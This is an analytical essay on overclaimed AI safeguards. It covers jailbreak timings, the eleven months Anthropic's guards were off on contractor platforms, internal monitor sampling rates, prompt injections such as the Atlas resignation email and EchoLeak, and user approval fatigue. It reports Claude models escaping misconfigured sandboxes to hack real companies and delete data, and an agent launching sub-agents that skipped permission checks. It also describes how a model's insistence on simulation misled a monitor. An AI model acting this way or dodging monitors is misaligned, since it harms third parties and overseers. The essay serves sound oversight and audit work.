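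In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse. It needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, so the six-hour result applies only to the earlier version.

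These times are hard to compare with the 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first test. Government experts often have help that ordinary attackers lack. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, let the testers read the safety monitors' internal reasoning, and turned off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. A criminal without that access would probably need longer. But thousands of people can try at once, and only one has to succeed.

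Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers automate the search too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. Readers need to know what the search found and whether the fixes held, as well as how much computation it used.

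### Claims that name a price

UK AISI has broken every system it tested, but safeguards still reduce risk when they make attacks harder. Suppose 1,000 people a year would misuse a chatbot if they could. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, perhaps 400 of them will find one. If it takes several hours of expert work, perhaps four will. The safeguard that takes hours to break stops 99% of the people who would have got past the weaker one.

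This benefit can disappear if the first person to find a jailbreak publishes it, since everyone else can then use it with little effort. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people produce known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The mitigations it listed included fixing the jailbreaks it finds and searching for widely available ones. The rating therefore depends partly on Anthropic's staff continuing to find and fix jailbreaks faster than they spread.

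A developer can avoid overclaiming by stating who attacked the safeguard, how much effort they spent, and when. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes close to doing this. In July, FAR.AI tested the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

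The statement about Fable 5 and Sol would still accurately describe the July test if somebody found a cheaper jailbreak in August, but it would be misleading if a developer repeated it a year later without the date. The statement is consistent with the June study in which adaptive attacks on Fable 5 sometimes succeeded, because a jailbreak that works on some requests is not necessarily universal.

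Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, arguing that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They also argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors offers nothing like the protection of good cryptography, which would take more computation to break than anyone can perform. That is a good reason not to call such a defence "robust" or "secure" without qualification. Stating the price of an attack is still useful because readers can compare it with the resources of the attackers they worry about. A $14,000 jailbreak might deter a curious amateur, but a well-funded weapons team could easily afford it.

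## Claims that safeguards are switched on everywhere

A filter can withstand every attack in a test and still protect nobody on traffic that never passes through it. Coverage is the share of models, users and traffic on which a mitigation is in fact running. Suppose a filter runs on a fraction c of the traffic and stops a fraction e of the attacks that reach it. If attacks are spread evenly across the traffic, the share that gets through is

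1 − c × e

For the filter described at the start, where e is 99% and c is 81%, the share that gets through is about 20%. Improving the filter to stop 99.9% of what it checks would only reduce that share to 19%, while extending the original filter to 99% of the traffic would reduce it to 2%. Red teaming measures e but not c, so a developer can spend thousands of hours on it without learning how much of the traffic the filter covers.

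A developer that gives its safeguard coverage as a percentage should also name the routes that aren't covered, because criminals who learn about an unfiltered route will favour it, even if it carries little traffic.

### What Anthropic reported in February

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For the company's stronger models, that rating depended heavily on classifier guards.

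Anthropic also disclosed who could use the models without the guards. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Claude Gov, a version for US government users with security clearances, had no set limit on users. Other exemptions covered a few hundred people. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic had said it vetted exempt users manually, looking at their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies.

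The February report describes two checks on coverage. Anthropic periodically inventoried its models on different platforms, and regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems to confirm that the guards blocked the same content on all of them. It expected outages of the guards to be rare, and wrote that if models answered harmful questions during one, it would consider that worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available.

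### Eleven months without the guards

When Anthropic published that report, the safeguards were not running on its human feedback platforms. They were off there from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

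The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the guards from blocking anything on these platforms. It also stopped the system from recording what the guards flagged, so no flagged exchange could reach a reviewer. To anyone watching for alerts, a platform without working guards would have looked the same as one that nobody was misusing.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, as a red-teamer for example.

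Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

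The review is good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models openly and often, but weaker evidence that nobody misused them at all. Staff could not read a dangerous transcript if Sonnet 5 failed to flag it. An attacker could also hide most easily among red-teamers, because they are supposed to ask for dangerous things. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, and an impostor had written five of the 378, a random selection of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

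Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning relies on the February report's assumption that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged in that report that it could not be confident about this. thezvi argues that a single conversation could help substantially if an attacker is stuck on one problem.

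### Why the February rating changed

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", one step higher than the rating it published at the time. It explains that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic also wrote that finding this gap made it think it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

The second reason still applies now that the safeguards are on. Switching them on closed one route, but the company had also learned that it could miss an open route for eleven months. thezvi reports that Anthropic's August rating for biological risk is also "low". The same August report gives some support to this caution, because Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, and that nobody had noticed for several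 generations of models.

The February statement was an overclaim, even if Anthropic believed it. It described the guards as a general protection for the company's stronger models and said that exemptions outside the two largest groups covered "a few hundred total users". Readers had no reason to suspect that tens of thousands of other people were using the models without the guards. Anthropic had evidence that the guards worked in three environments, and it had a list of the exemptions it knew about. It could have written that its tests had confirmed the guards in those environments and that it had not checked other routes.

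Comparing the 50,000 contractors with the 10,000 exemptions does not show that the hidden gap was five times as large as the biggest disclosed one.

| People without the guards | Reported size | Who vetted them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of one life sciences company | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anthropic |
| Claude Gov users | No set limit | The US government |
| Other exempt users | A few hundred people | Anthropic |
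| Contractors on human feedback platforms | About 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges | Outside vendors |

But the counts measure different things. The 10,000 is a limit on how many people may be exempt at once, and the company might not use all its exemptions. The 50,000 is the number of people who had access over eleven months, and many may have left before others started. The 133 million is the number of exchanges, and Anthropic gave no such figure for exempt users. A fair comparison would need the number of unguarded exchanges per month in each group. Vetting is easier to compare, because Anthropic or the government had examined the exempt users and Anthropic had not examined the contractors.

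In February, Anthropic repeated its earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which would be at most about 33 to 67 days over eleven months. By comparison, the safeguards were off for contractors for all eleven months, or roughly 335 days, although the general public could not use the contractors' platforms.

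Anthropic confirmed a second failure involving contractors in April 2026, after an outside tip. A few contractors had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological guards. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

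### Monitoring that reads only a sample

A safeguard can also be designed to cover only part of the traffic. In February, Anthropic listed "internal monitoring" among its mitigations against sabotage by its own models. In August, it disclosed how much of its internal traffic the automated monitors read, which is much more useful. The table draws on the accounts by ai.rud.is and thezvi.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
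|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds | 100% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These rates apply to most internal users, but not all. The chance of catching a problem also depends on how many requests the agent makes and whether the sampled ones look harmful. If an agent does something harmful in a single request, a monitor that randomly samples 0.2% of requests has a 0.2% chance of sampling it. If the agent makes 500 requests during a long task, the monitor has a 63% chance of sampling at least one (1 − 0.998^500), but that request may look innocent. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating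 all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

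### Tests with an open door

Developers often test a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. They also turn off the safeguards that would normally block hacking, to measure what the model can do. A claim that the sandbox is closed means that every route to real systems is blocked. If that is wrong, there may be nothing else to stop the model.

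In 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. Claude Mythos 5 got into a real security company's database. In the earliest incident, in January, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

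Nobody noticed these incidents for months. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the earliest incident then known, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own, and Casar argued that Anthropic's systems might never have caught the problem. The January incident came to light only in August, about seven months later.

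OpenAI's failure was different because its sandbox was sealed. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and in July the company disclosed that models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. Calling the sandbox sealed could have been an honest error, since a reasonable check of the settings might have found nothing wrong. The statement that Claude had no internet access was false from the start, and trying to open a website from inside the sandbox would have disproved it.

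In a third case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This was not the same kind of containment failure, because nobody had claimed the test was offline.

### Searching for the rest

Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete. The company looked through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. But the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts quickly had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the January incident.

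Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, but four cases are not many. A method that detects only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). The conclusion also covers only severe cases. In an earlier review of its recent internal tests, Anthropic found various sandbox mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

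Anthropic also corrected its explanation. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they thought the internet around them was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

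The correction affects the residual risk. Closing the sandbox would solve the problem if a configuration mistake were the whole explanation, but if the models are also willing to do harm to finish a task, the danger returns whenever a sandbox fails. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

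### What Anthropic changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run, blocks attempts to leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

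Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also tell a model what it may not do instead of describing its environment, so "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access". A configuration mistake had made the old sentence false, and that sentence may have given the models a reason to doubt that the internet they saw was real. The new instruction stays valid even if the configuration is wrong, but it only works if the model obeys it.

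Anthropic checked whether other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked all three. This is evidence that the classifiers work, but it doesn't show that the tests were protected, because Anthropic runs such tests with those classifiers off. A new monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned Anthropic most, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

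### Known because somebody looked

These failures are public because the companies investigated and published what they found. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed its gaps partly to encourage other developers to look for the same ones, and no competitor has published anything comparable. This is not evidence that competitors' safeguards are on everywhere, since they may not have looked for gaps or may not have published what they found.

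thezvi came away from the August report mildly reassured, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected Anthropic to reveal so many of them. This judgment depends on the disclosed failures making up a large part of the total, and thezvi says it would reverse if they were a small sample of many similar ones. Casar was less satisfied. The congressman had asked how many times in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and complained that the company neither answered the question nor released the logs he had requested.

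Disclosure is also limited evidence of diligence. Anthropic started its search for sandbox incidents because of OpenAI's announcement, and it learned about the contractors' stolen access from a tip. It acted quickly in both cases once it knew, but its routine monitoring had not alerted it to either problem.

### Checks that would have found the gaps

Anthropic already had an inventory and test prompts in February, but neither covered the feedback platforms. An inventory that staff write from memory tends to be incomplete. A more reliable method is to start from the servers that run the models and list everything that sends them requests, including contractors' platforms, internal tools and outside testers.

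The developer can then compare the number of exchanges its models answered with the number its guards checked and could block. Anthropic's feedback platforms had 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day, so a daily comparison should have revealed the gap almost immediately, even if nobody had remembered that the platforms existed.

Test prompts have to be sent the same way as real requests. A harmless prompt that the safeguards are supposed to block, sent from an ordinary account on Anthropic's own systems, would not have carried the internal setting that caused the failure. To detect it, somebody had to send the prompt from a contractor's account. A company with six routes, five models and four types of account has 120 combinations to test, which an automated system can manage. If the company runs the tests once a month, a gap could stay open for a month.

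The same method works for sandboxes. Before a test begins, a script inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address that the developer controls, and the test should start only if the attempt fails. Anthropic now also recommends that its partners have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the test, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

A guard's flags should be logged even when blocking is turned off. A company may have good reasons to turn off blocking for some users, such as researchers who study dangerous biology, but it still needs to see what they ask. Such logs would also have revealed the failure on the feedback platforms. Red-teamers there were deliberately asking for harmful content, so a log with many flagged requests and no blocked ones should have looked suspicious.

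A second monitor run on the stored transcripts can provide a similar check. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. By February 2026, Anthropic had made this work a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. If those classifiers had been run on contractors' transcripts, they might have flagged exchanges that the real-time guards should have blocked.

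These checks might all have missed the flaw that OpenAI's models used, because the sandbox could have passed an ordinary connection test. To guard against unknown flaws, a developer needs another safeguard that works after the first has failed, such as a monitor that stops a test when the model reaches something outside it. In Anthropic's experiments, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the three incidents it had studied in depth. When an outside partner runs the test on its own systems, the partner has to keep such a monitor running, and Anthropic has to check whether it does.

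## Safeguards that depend on the user

An AI agent that reads email or web pages for its user also reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, that text contains instructions, and the agent carries them out using the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates this on Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

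The damage depends on what the agent can access. Data can leak from any system that combines private information, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Removing any one of the three would prevent the leak, but an assistant that answers email needs them all.

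Developers also cannot reliably stop a model from obeying injected text, for the reasons that distinguish prompt injection from database injection. So they leave part of the work to the user, who has to approve actions, check what the agent did, limit its access, or choose trustworthy tools. These operator-dependent mitigations often rely on someone who bought the agent to save time.

### Who does the work in three products

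The table compares OpenAI's December 2025 post about Atlas with Anthropic's November 2026 security documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, and Microsoft's December 2025 security documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Outlook, Word and other office programs.

| Product | Safeguard | What it depends on | Does the developer say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Training the model against newly found attacks | Design, and OpenAI continuing to find attacks | Yes |
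| Atlas | Staying logged out of sites the task does not need | User | Yes |
| Atlas | Confirmation before a purchase or an email | User | Yes |
| Atlas | Narrow, specific instructions | User | Yes, adding that risk remains |
| Claude Code | Automatic review of actions by a classifier | Design, unless the organisation turns it off | Yes |
| Claude Code | Manual approval of edits and commands | User | Yes |
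| Claude Code | Folder boundary in manual mode | User | Yes |
| Claude Code | Sandbox enforced by the operating system | Design, once somebody turns it on | Yes |
| Claude Code | Use of trusted outside tools | User or administrator | Yes |
| Copilot | Classifiers that look for injected instructions | Design, and Microsoft keeping them up to date | Partly |
| Copilot | Removal of unnecessary ways for data to leave | Design | Yes |
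| Copilot | Approval before actions such as sending email | User | Yes, but not that users may approve carelessly |
| Copilot | Access only to what the user may open | Design, and administrators keeping permissions tight | Partly, in separate advice to administrators |
| Copilot | Labels that restrict sensitive files | Administrator | Yes |

The folder boundary shows why the third column matters. Claude Code's file tools ask before they touch anything outside the project's folder. Anthropic explains that the boundary is only a prompt, and that once a user approves a command in Bash, a program for running typed commands, the command can change any file the user can. A reader who saw only the words "working directory boundary" might think it blocks access to other folders. Users who want a real barrier have to turn on the sandbox.

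OpenAI makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Codex, separating the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* adds that Codex's cloud version works without internet access by default. It advises users who turn access on to allow only the sites they need and to "always review Codex's outputs and work log". The default protects people who never read this advice, but those who change it have to keep reviewing Codex's work indefinitely.

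Microsoft describes Copilot less carefully. It says that its classifiers "detect and block prompt injection at multiple layers", and a few lines later that they "detect and reduce" it. The second version is accurate. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) explained that such defences are probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to work but may miss some instances. The unqualified "detect and block" was therefore an overclaim by Microsoft's own account, and it was still online five months later.

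### What the tool standard requires

Many agents connect to databases, payment services and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the standard's page on these connections, advises that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from with good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement.

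The MCP specification uses "MUST" for several duties of the people who run tools, such as checking inputs and controlling access. It uses "SHOULD" for asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and for showing the user what information is about to be sent. The protocol also "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so an application that never asks its user anything can comply. A company that wrote "our agent uses MCP, so a person approves every action" would be presenting a recommendation as a guarantee.

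Under the same standard, applications must distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless the description comes from a trusted server. Anthropic reviews tools against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it tells Claude Code users that it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server". Users and administrators therefore have to decide which servers to trust, though few of them can audit a server themselves.

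### A threat model that admits the dependence

The community that maintains the open-source project OpenClaw has revised its threat model since February. The entries on prompt injection are now under *Execution (AML.TA0005)*. The residual risk of an attacker changing what the agent's tools do is still "High - relies on user judgment", and user approval is still the only mitigation listed.

A neighbouring entry covers attackers who disguise a command so that it matches the list of commands the user has already approved. If that works, the software never asks the user to approve the command. In February OpenClaw rated this risk "High" because nothing cleaned up disguised commands. The software now undoes some common disguises, but the rating is still "High" because this "narrows but does not eliminate" the problem. Adding a safeguard without lowering the rating is a good sign.

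The entry on direct prompt injection has changed more. In February it listed the residual risk as "Critical". The rating now depends on the model. Ordinary attacks on the recommended models succeed in a low single-digit percentage of attempts, while adaptive attackers still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defences. This agrees with the retests of published defences and gives readers both rates. OpenClaw's summary table of risks is less helpful. It still ranks direct injection as critical and omits the threat that "relies on user judgment", although that threat's entry rates it "High".

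### How often users catch a dangerous action

Approval prompts have sometimes been considered safer than they are. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking before every command and file change "a safe default". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* said approval "keeps users safe", but warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

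In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. The rejections suggest that users do read some requests. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, so the two rates are not comparable measures of vigilance.

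To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

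Having a person check the commands as well would have added little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so both together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, so they and the classifier evidently tended to miss the same commands.

A vendor ran this study in an artificial setting and published it to support a product change. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care, and a real attacker would try to make the command look innocent. Even if ordinary users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would approve about 59% of such commands.

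Many users had also stopped seeing the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users refused 13.6% of them in the three-quarters of sessions that had prompts, they would block about 10% of dangerous commands overall (0.75 × 0.136).

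### From 90% on paper to 9%

Suppose a company tests an approval step before launching an agent. It gives employees 100 harmful requests and plenty of time to review them, and the employees refuse 90. The company records that human approval stops 90% of harmful actions. Six months later, the same employees see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all harmless, and read about one in ten, approving the rest. They now refuse about 9% of harmful requests (0.9 × 0.1). The table compares this invented case with Anthropic's results.

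| Who reviews | Harmful actions stopped, per 100 | Harmful actions approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the company's test | 90 | 10 |
| The same employees reading one request in ten | 9 | 91 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 14 | 86 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |

If the harm would cost $5 million a year with no safeguards, the company's test implies a residual risk of $500,000 a year. In practice the residual risk is $4.55 million, although the software works as it did on the first day.

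Readers could not infer this from the approval rate alone. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and users approve 97%. The 30 requests they refuse might include all 10 harmful ones. But if they refuse requests at random, the chance that they catch even one harmful request is less than a third. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to plant harmful requests and count how many users refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did.

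In auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who approves actions. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

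In another outside evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections (72 scenarios run ten times each) succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the repeats add little information, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4%, not the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give. The evaluators had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model rather than the system under test.

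Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The 13.6% result makes this recommendation look less reasonable than it is, because someone who checks three important changes a week can give each one more attention than someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the day. But the study did not test that kind of review, so it gives no basis for assuming that such review catches 90%.

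### EchoLeak

User approval doesn't help when the agent leaks data without asking. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could read the email along with internal files and send some of the files' contents to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

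Copilot had protections against this, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on links, and a restriction on the outside sites that Copilot's interface could contact. The email could also tell Copilot not to mention it, so a careful employee would have seen nothing suspicious.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, saying that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of attacks. The lack of evidence offers limited reassurance, since victims would not have noticed a theft and the statement depends on what Microsoft could learn from its records.

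On 8 May, while the flaw was still secret, a post on Microsoft's security blog put the responsibility on customers. In *Securing Microsoft M365 Copilot and AI with Microsoft's Suite of Security Products*, kevintaylor-ms (2025) wrote that organisations "must guard against" risks such as prompt injection, and introduced a guide to the Microsoft products that could help. The advice had some merit, since tighter permissions would have left Copilot with less to leak. But customers could not have known about the flaw or repaired it, while Microsoft could do both.

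According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs maintained that an attacker could take any data from Copilot's context, the material it had gathered for its answer. Microsoft has since written that the attack could, "in certain conditions", extract "limited data to which the victim already has access". Both descriptions can be correct, but Microsoft's sounds milder than it is. The data is limited only to what the victim can open, which is a great deal if the victim is a finance director.

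According to its July 2025 article, Microsoft sensibly does not rely on blocking every injection, and tries to ensure that a successful one does no harm. Where it can, it uses what it calls deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, but not that others will. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another chain of flaws through which Copilot could leak emails and files, this time after a single click.

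When Microsoft cannot otherwise detect or prevent a danger, it relies on the user's explicit consent, which it says can be "a very effective mitigation". Its example is an email that Copilot drafts and the user has to send. People probably read a message sent under their own name more closely than a routine command, but Microsoft gives no figure for how often they catch a bad draft.

A year after EchoLeak, administrators gained a stronger remedy, a policy that stops Copilot from processing external email, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). The policy doesn't rely on employees to recognise an attack, but an administrator has to create it, and it may make Copilot much less useful to a sales team whose customers all write from outside. Microsoft claims only that the block "helps organizations reduce the risk", which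 is suitably modest because hidden instructions can also arrive in a shared document or a web page.

### Honest disclosure or risk transfer

In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. Six months later, the security company LayerX tricked Atlas and other AI browsers into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

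It is reasonable to call such a warning honest disclosure, since no developer has a complete fix to withhold. Users also know things the developer does not, such as whether a task needs access to their bank account, and some of OpenAI's advice lets them use that knowledge. An agent in logged-out mode cannot get into an account to spend money from it, even if an attacker fools the agent completely. Willison, a frequent critic of agent security, called OpenAI's approach to Codex "sensible" because internet access is off by default, and the setting comes with a list of permitted sites and a clear warning.

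The opposing case is that users can't reliably do the checking. They cannot inspect text that an attacker has hidden from them, and the testers in Anthropic's study missed most commands that were in plain view. In August 2026, the same month it published evidence that people review commands and code badly, Anthropic still told Claude Code users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval."

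Some warnings also ask users to give up what the developer is selling. OpenAI advertises an agent that can do a person's daily tasks using the same data they use, then advises against telling it to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported that experts saw the risks as "a feature not a bug", and that OpenAI's admission raised doubts about whether agents can ever work safely on the open web. If they cannot, a warning lets the developer keep the revenue while users bear the losses. People who never saw the warning may also bear losses, such as an accountant's clients whose tax records are in the inbox.

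An honest warning can still transfer risk to the user. Anthropic's statement that it does not audit MCP servers does this, though customers are better off knowing it. A developer overclaims when it also counts the user's work as its own protection. The ISO draft on machinery avoids this by separating the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's precautions. An AI developer could likewise report the risk when nobody reads the confirmation prompts, and then the reduction it has measured when ordinary users do. A browser maker fails to separate the two if it rates the risk of unwanted purchases "low" because users confirm each one, without measuring how often they notice a wrong one.

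## How to check a safety document for overclaims

A reader who has only the published text can find claims that are stronger than the evidence the developer gives for them. In Anthropic's February risk report, for example, the claims were worded more confidently in the summary than in the body. But the reader cannot attack a filter or count the traffic that passes through it, and close reading would not have revealed that Anthropic's guards were off on its contractors' platforms.

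Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers who make safety claims to submit a "claim inventory" with each paper. The inventory would list every claim, its scope, the material needed to check it, and any uncertainty from limited access or later changes to the model. When a developer has not supplied one, readers can build it themselves.

### Eight steps

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a good document to practise on because it is detailed and includes a change log.

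1. Isolate each claim. In its overview, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". That is one claim about single requests and another about long sessions, and they need different tests. Readers should also separate a reported score from the judgment that the score is good enough.

2. Note which models, users, attackers and dates the claim covers. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks "that met these criteria". It judged a jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities. The testers may therefore have got some forbidden answers, and the passage does not include how many hours they spent trying.

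3. Place the claim on the five-grade scale, from eliminated to accepted. Training Astra to refuse dangerous requests reduces a risk by design. OpenAI's programme for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks is an operator-dependent mitigation, because it works only while staff keep fixing them. If the text is too vague for a reader to choose a grade, that is worth writing down.

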